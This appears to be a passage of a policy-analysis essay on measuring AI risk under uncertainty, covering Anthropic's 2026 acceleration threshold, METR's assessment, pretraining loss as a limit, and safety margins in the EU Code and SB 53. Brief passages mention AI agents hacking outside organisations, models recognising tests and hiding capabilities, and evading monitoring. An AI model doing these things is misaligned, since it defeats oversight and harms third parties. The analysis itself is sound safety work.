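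Bayesians object that people can still give a single probability. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes every P(doom) as a subjective probability, a degree of belief that only has to be consistent with the person's other beliefs, so someone who knows little can still give one. On this view, actions also reveal probabilities. A government that refuses to spend $10 million to prevent a $1 billion catastrophe is acting as if the catastrophe's probability is below 1%.

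That argument is sound, but the refusal shows only whether the government's estimate is above or below 1%, not how easily new evidence would change it. A Bayesian can represent this with a distribution over possible probabilities, wide for an ignorant expert and narrow for an informed one. Lohn objects that analysts can rarely justify the specific shape such a distribution must have. But Lohn's own conversion to a probability also needs justification, since dividing the ignorance equally turned 25% into almost 50%.

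There is therefore a stronger case for using triplets to report evidence than to calculate a final probability. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory, agrees that it offers a rich language for describing evidence. No one knows whether experts would answer the new questions accurately, and Lohn notes that they have more practice with probabilities.

### Choosing under a range of probabilities

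Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells the story of a computer company that carefully forecast the demand for computing power but never asked whether customers would want it in mainframes or laptops. Even with an accurate forecast, the company would not have known what to build. A decision also depends on what each option would achieve, and comparing the options can show how much of the uncertainty matters to the decision.

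Suppose that a successful attack through a company's AI system would cost $1 billion, and that its probability is between 1% and 32%, roughly the range from the triplet. The company has four options, with illustrative costs:

| Option | Expected cost at 1% | Expected cost at 32% | Most it can exceed the cheapest option by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $10 million | $320 million | $240 million |
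| Add safeguards for $20 million that cut the risk by 80% | $22 million | $84 million | $12 million |
| Withdraw the system for $80 million, removing the risk | $80 million | $80 million | $70 million |
| Withdraw all its AI systems for $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | $90 million |

Iskandar describes several rules for such cases. Interval dominance rejects an option if its best expected result is worse than another option's worst. This eliminates withdrawing every system, which costs $100 million, because safeguards have an expected cost of at most $84 million. Maximality rejects an option if some other option is better at every probability in the range. It rejects none of the remaining three, because doing nothing is cheapest below 2.5%, safeguards are cheapest between 2.5% and 30%, and withdrawing the system is cheapest above 30%.

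A very cautious company could choose the option with the best worst case, which is to withdraw the system. Withdrawal would save $4 million compared with safeguards if the probability is 32%, but cost $58 million more if it is 1%. Another rule is to work out how much more each option could cost than the cheapest one across the range of probabilities, and choose the option for which that maximum is smallest. Safeguards are the clear choice under this rule, because they never cost more than $12 million above the cheapest option.

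The decision is therefore the same across most of the range from 1% to 32%. Further research is useful only if it could show that the probability is below 2.5% or above 30%. Raising Belief in the jump from 2% to about 5% would rule out doing nothing, because the attack's lowest probability would then be about 2.5%. One of the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project made a similar point about much larger stakes, writing that a 1% chance and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies are both "too damn high" and so should lead to the same policy response.

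## How acceleration was measured at Anthropic in 2026

A company that commits to act when a measurement crosses a threshold has to judge whether an uncertain measurement has crossed it. Anthropic faced this problem in 2026 because its safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In August the company said it had not yet met the threshold, and in November it said it had, although the central estimates of the pace were close to double both times.

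### The threshold and its consequences

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the main terms of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic would meet the threshold if a single model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company came to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress across its models. A doubling means "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at the baseline pace.

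Anthropic compares the pace of progress with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. It must be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of the doubling. It must also seem likely that continuing the trend would bring even more acceleration.

At the threshold, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by human or AI insiders. It also plans more ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and better internal searches for ways around the models' safeguards. None of these measures would stop training. The policy has stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

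### The February and August reports

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. It relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

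Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered gains.

The private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

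Describing an estimate of 1.97 as "less than two" leaves out its uncertainty. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.3 (an illustrative figure), there would be a 46% chance that the true value was above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but calls it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

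### METR's access and its estimate

METR published a broader assessment on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind it. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training computation, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic also shared scores for unreleased models, but METR did not test those models itself. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

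Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can clearly grade the result. The benchmark evidence came from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
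| AECI scores under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty about statistical assumptions such as how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Changing that assumption produced the range in the second row, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An analyst who put only the 1.5 to 2.8 interval into a simulation would therefore almost rule out a pace that METR considers possible.

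METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case 1.9 could still be right for Anthropic.

METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence the public cannot see. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. Outsiders can examine the AECI scores but have to treat METR's overall figure as expert judgement.

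### A jump or a steeper slope

A sudden improvement in one model can look like a lasting change of pace. The simplest test for a change of pace fits two straight lines that meet at a break date τ:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here t is time, b is the pace before the break and b + c is the pace after it, so the acceleration is (b + c) / b. METR's trend for AECI after October 2025 rises about 29 points a year. An acceleration of 1.9 therefore implies an earlier pace of about 15 points a year.

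The result can depend heavily on the break date. Suppose, for illustration, that a score rises by 15 points a year for three years, except for a single jump of 6 points halfway through the third year. The underlying pace never changes. Lines through the scores at the start, the break and the end give:

| Break date | Pace before | Pace after | Apparent acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the third year | 15 | 21 | 1.4 times |
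| Just before the jump | 15 | 27 | 1.8 times |
| Just after the jump | 17.4 | 15 | 0.9 times |

An analyst who chooses the break date after seeing the jump will tend to find an acceleration. Reporting the result for several break dates shows how much it depends on that choice.

The measured acceleration also depends on when the baseline starts. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of 90% to April 2024, just after METR's baseline begins. If Anthropic's models followed the same pattern, their recent pace would be about 3.6 times (1.9 × 1.9) their pace before April 2024. METR's later baseline suits the policy better, since the policy requires comparison with the fastest sustained pace without much help from AI. But Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a period before late 2025, which could make the subsequent increase look larger than it was.

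*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) tracks the estimate across Anthropic's system cards, which the company publishes with new models. Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 in a card for a Haiku model. Adding newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. Mowshowitz says that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no later change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

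Progress may have both jumped and sped up. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader who redrew METR's graph found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted well. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump may have come from a larger model. If so, progress could slow again once growth in computing power returns to trend.

These readings give similar accounts of the past year but different forecasts. With a starting pace of 15 points a year, a single jump with no lasting change implies a gain of 15 points next year, a jump plus a moderate acceleration implies about 25, and METR's steeper line implies 29. A simulation should therefore first sample which reading is right, then sample the pace under that reading.

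### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called that figure substantially uncertain. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

That 80% matters because Anthropic's policy has two baselines, the earlier pace of progress and the pace without AI's help. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. The actual pace is 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, times that, so it is double the first baseline but not the second. To be double the second as well, progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as before, assuming AI still accounted for 80% of the increase.

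In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses the comparison with the past to conclude that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra also estimates how much AI must speed up researchers to double the pace of progress. Progress depends on computing power and on better algorithms, and the growth of computing power hasn't accelerated. If algorithms provided half of the earlier progress, they must improve three times as fast, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Cotra assumes that finding better algorithms depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. Tripling the rate of discovery without more computing power then takes nine (3²) times as much work. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra estimates that a speed-up of about ten times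 is needed.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12x, although METR considered this very loose evidence. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but its paper *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses the amount of code to calculate that researchers' output has more than doubled, but others at METR dispute this.

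In the same simple model, leaving out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, a twofold speed-up for researchers makes algorithms improve √2, or 1.4, times as fast and raises the overall pace by a factor of 1.2. A 12-fold speed-up raises it by a factor of 2.2. The sixfold disagreement about researchers' speed-up therefore becomes a less than twofold disagreement about the overall pace, but the range still includes the threshold.

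### Anthropic's two November statements

In autumn 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors in a prospectus. Zinner compares three versions of it. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

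In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day Anthropic amended the prospectus again and said it had met the threshold. It cited its expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, not the performance of its current models.

Both statements can be true because the card covers one model, while the prospectus covers the direction of Anthropic's research. Suppose, for illustration, that progress up to Mythos 5.2 was 1.9 times the baseline pace, and that Anthropic expected the next models to raise this to 2.3. Mythos 5.2 would not have met the threshold, but Anthropic would have, because it expected the pace to double.

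Expectations are worth counting because benchmark scores reflect research that has already happened, and small changes of pace take time to show. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an upper limit of 158.4. At METR's estimated rates, the acceleration adds a little over one point a month. If Anthropic's scores are similarly uncertain, the error in a single score could hide almost four months of extra progress.

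Waiting for near-certainty that Anthropic had passed its threshold of two would take even longer. The 95% interval for AECI runs from 1.5 to 2.8 around an estimate of 1.9. If the interval kept the same proportions, its lower end would pass two only when the estimate reached about 2.5. By then, Anthropic would probably have been above the threshold for some time.

But nobody outside Anthropic can check the expectation. Anthropic did not say in the prospectus which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, but Anthropic has not linked that model to its decision.

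### Pretraining loss as a measure

Later in November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that is less dependent on benchmarks. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage known as pretraining. The model's loss is its average error on text it has not seen:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave that token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

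Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. He proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that it has improved alongside advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

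Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with his own company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't reflect the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the figures:

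| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

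### A smooth input and a hidden jump

A smooth loss curve can miss a large jump in capability, as it did between GPT-4o and o3. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, so the drop of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 equals about one month of that trend. The two models' AECI scores differ by 22 points, or almost a year and a half of progress at Anthropic's earlier pace. A risk model that used loss as its only measure of capability would have left the estimated success rate of every attack step almost unchanged.

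To avoid this, an analyst can split the forecast into two parts:

capability = capability predicted from loss + gain from later training

Suppose the part forecast from loss has a standard error of 2 points, and the gain from reinforcement learning is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 22 points. These numbers are illustrative, although the upper limit matches o3's lead over GPT-4o. The gain then has a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and the total has a standard deviation of √(2² + 6.4²), or 6.7 points. Even a perfect forecast from loss would reduce the total uncertainty by only about 5%, so research into what reinforcement learning will add would be much more useful.

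Capabilities can also jump when training loss falls, even if later training doesn't change. In experiments on emergent abilities, scores on some exams began to improve only after a model's training loss fell below a certain level.

Loss has not stayed on a steady trend either. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two lines to OpenAI's data and found that after February 2026 the loss fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast as before. A forecaster who extended the earlier line would have missed this change, even leaving aside reinforcement learning. The data come from 13 models tested on text from OpenAI's own codebase, so the ratio may not apply to other companies or other kinds of text. Kaplan's comparison has the same limitation, because each company measures loss on its own code. According to oaoage, outsiders can compare the slopes of the companies' curves but not their levels.

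Using loss as a limit could make it less reliable. A company could change its training or the test format so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker. It could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and that flawed ones appear to have contributed to recent incidents.

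Kaplan therefore wants to track loss alongside three other measures: overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The capability score would have shown o3's improvement over GPT-4o. Tracking the research speed-up could give earlier warning, but METR's assessment shows how uncertain that measure still is.

A limit on training computation could also miss large gains. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said, according to 机器之心, that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

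## Safety margins in the EU Code of Practice

Anthropic itself wrote the threshold that it judged it had crossed in November 2026. Developers that offer their most advanced models in the European Union must also comply with the AI Act, which requires them to assess and reduce large-scale risks. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives the details. Its chapter on safety and security requires companies to leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

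### Scope and enforcement

The chapter covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who led the drafting assumed this would cover 5 to 15 companies. But in a statement accompanying the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models may pass the limit within a few years.

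The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign must show compliance with the AI Act in some other way. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

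The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It prefers to start with technical discussions, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, but it can demand information, test models itself, require safeguards and have a model withdrawn. Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

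The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked into outside organisations. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the law may not apply when a jump in capabilities first appears, which is usually in an unreleased model.

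### From risk model to decision

Measure 3.3 of the Code requires companies to model each risk by setting out the pathways through which a model could cause harm. Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate the probability and severity of that harm. Both measures require methods that are at least "state of the art", which the Code's glossary defines only as the forefront of research, governance and technology. Jackson and colleagues point out that experts have not agreed on which methods qualify.

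The Code allows a risk estimate to take almost any form, including a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate". No one can propagate uncertainty through a word, and the word might stay the same even if a jump in capabilities made harm ten times as likely.

Companies must also forecast their own progress. For each risk, they define tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They then estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier any of their models has reached. Measure 1.1 allows them to give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and requires them to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing for emergent behaviours, whose timing nobody can predict.

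Measure 4.1 then requires companies to apply their criteria with a safety margin that is "appropriate" and takes three kinds of uncertainty into account:

| Uncertainty about | Examples in the Code | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of risk | Capabilities improve after the assessment | The score is out of date |
| Assessments | Tests fail to bring out everything the model can do; similar assessments have been inaccurate | The score was too low from the start |
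| Safeguards | Someone gets around them or switches them off | The same capability does more harm |

The first row covers a capability jump. If a risk is unacceptable, or is foreseeably about to become so, Measure 4.2 requires the company to fix the problem before proceeding. The company must also send the AI Office a report that details its safety margin and lists the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. It must update this report at least every six months for its most capable models, with a few exceptions.

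The Code does not explain how to calculate the margin, nor does it require companies to base it on their forecasts.

### An illustrative margin

Suppose a company judges that a model becomes dangerous at 200 points on a capability index. Its models gain two points a month, which lies between the earlier and later paces in METR's analysis of Anthropic, and it tests them every six months. A model that scores just under 188 today will still be just under 200 at the next test if progress stays on trend. If a jump could add another seven months of progress, the company has to act earlier:

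trigger = danger level − monthly gain × (months between tests + months added by a jump)

200 − 2 × (6 + 7) = 174

Seven months is Epoch AI's central estimate of Claude Mythos Preview's lead in exploiting software flaws, and its interval ran from 3 to 13 months. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a jump before the next test, and that its size is equally likely to be 3, 7 or 13 months. The company can then compare four triggers:

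| Trigger | Margin covers | Chance that a model just below the trigger reaches 200 before the next test | Chance of a false alarm for a model exactly at the trigger | Warning time on trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 188 | Ordinary growth | 10% | 0% | 6 months |
| 182 | Growth and a 3-month jump | 7% | 90% | 9 months |
| 174 | Growth and a 7-month jump | 3% | 93% | 13 months |
| 162 | Growth and a 13-month jump | 0% | 97% | 19 months |

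A false alarm here means that the model would not have reached 200 before the next test. Any margin that allows for jumps will mostly produce false alarms, because jumps are unlikely in any one period. Such a margin can still be worthwhile. A model at 180 has a 1 in 15 chance of reaching 200 before the next test, so acting makes sense if it would prevent a loss at least 15 times as large as the loss it causes. If the chance of a jump were 1% instead of 10%, the prevented loss would have to be 150 times as large.

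The company can reduce the cost by responding in stages. It might only start monthly tests when the model passes 162, and add the more expensive safeguards at a higher trigger. With monthly tests, the trigger for a seven-month jump rises from 174 to 184, because at the trend rate the model gains only two points between tests. More frequent testing doesn't reduce the other 14 points of the margin, because a new model could gain them all at once.

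These triggers treat the test score as exact. Suppose the tests may also have understated the model's ability by six points. Adding this to the 14 points for a jump gives 20. If the two errors are independent, an analyst might combine them as √(14² + 6²), or about 15, because both are unlikely to be large at once. But a model whose capabilities have just jumped may also be better at recognising tests and hiding what it can do. Both errors would then have the same cause, so the company should allow for the full 20 points.

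Uncertainty about safeguards cannot be measured on this scale. If a company believes its safeguards stop 90% of misuse but they actually stop 50%, five times as much misuse gets through as it expects. To allow for that error, it would have to set its limit at a fifth of the risk it is willing to accept.

### The gap between tests in company policies

Some of the companies' earlier safety policies set explicit retesting intervals. They measured progress in effective computation, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. OpenAI's first policy, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective computation more than doubled. In its May 2024 policy, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's May 2025 policy set the interval at a fourfold increase or six months of improvements in fine-tuning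 and similar techniques.

If training computation grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year (an illustrative figure), effective computation grows 12-fold a year. It then doubles in about three months, quadruples in about seven and grows sixfold in about nine.

A trigger based on training computation makes tests more frequent when a company scales up faster, but it can miss improvements that need little extra training, such as better tools or more computing power for each answer. The Code lets companies choose trigger points based on time, training computation, stages of development, user access, the computing power used to run a model, or the tools and access the model has. Combining several of these would miss fewer improvements.

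Google DeepMind's 2025 framework added early-warning tests. Each has an alert threshold, and reaching it is meant to show that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. The trigger at 174 uses the same idea. How useful the alert is depends on how far below the dangerous level the company sets it.

Such policies change often. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared companies' frameworks with Measure 4.1, using versions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI dated between April and September that year. Anthropic has since replaced its version. The new version's threshold for accelerating AI research includes expected progress, so it gives earlier warning, as a safety margin would, but the policy doesn't state how much earlier.

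Anthropic's risk reports of February and August 2026 were six months apart, the longest gap the Code normally allows between updates. In that time, its models would gain 7.5 points at the earlier pace of 15 points a year, or 14.5 points at METR's later estimate of 29 a year. A company that set a 7.5-point safety margin based on the earlier pace would use it up in about three months at the later one.

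### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is more specific about harm than the EU's Code. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be a listed type, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Large developers must publish how they assess these risks. The Code names four risks that companies must always assess (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) but sets no threshold for deaths or damage.

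SB 53 sets no probability threshold for a "material" risk, requires no safety margin and, like the Code, largely lets developers choose how to assess risk. Suppose the three-step attack would cause $2 billion in damage. A developer that multiplied the average success rates would estimate its probability at 0.5%, while one that allowed for a jump affecting all three steps would estimate it at 5.2%. The first might decide that the risk is immaterial and the second that it is material, even though they agree about every individual step.

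### A margin without a method

A company that follows the Code chooses its own danger level, tests and margin. In the illustrative calculation, a company that preferred not to act could assume no jump and set the trigger at 188, while one that allowed for the largest jump would set it at 162. Both could call their margins appropriate, but if capabilities followed the trend, the first would act 13 months later than the second. METR's (2025) template for helping companies apply the Code also asks for "appropriate safety margins".

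CSET observes that companies set their own level of acceptable risk under the Code, but that fixing the criteria in advance stops them from adjusting that level just before deployment. They can still revise their frameworks, but they must explain each change and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. This protects against companies loosening their safety margins under pressure, but they can still choose narrow margins at the start.

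The drafters kept the wording flexible because the science is young. The Code calls finding the most effective methods "an evolving challenge", and a number written into it in 2025 could have become outdated. A fixed margin of 16 points would have covered 13 months of progress at Anthropic's earlier pace, but less than seven months at its later pace. A precise rule could also encourage companies to meet the number and stop looking for better methods.

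This is a good argument against fixing the size of the margin, but a weaker one against requiring companies to show how they calculated it. A company could report its assumed pace of progress, the time between tests, the size and probability of a jump, and the expected rate of false alarms even if no one has settled on the right values. Experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) took a similar approach to risk tiers, recommending quantitative modelling where possible and systematic qualitative modelling elsewhere. Touzet and colleagues go further, sketching a system in which independent experts audit each developer's risk model and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

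The AI Office could ask for these inputs now, since companies must already give it the details of their margins, but checking them would be harder. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began, while the chapter's chairs had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. Outside researchers can't easily do the checking instead, because companies only have to publish summaries of their reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.
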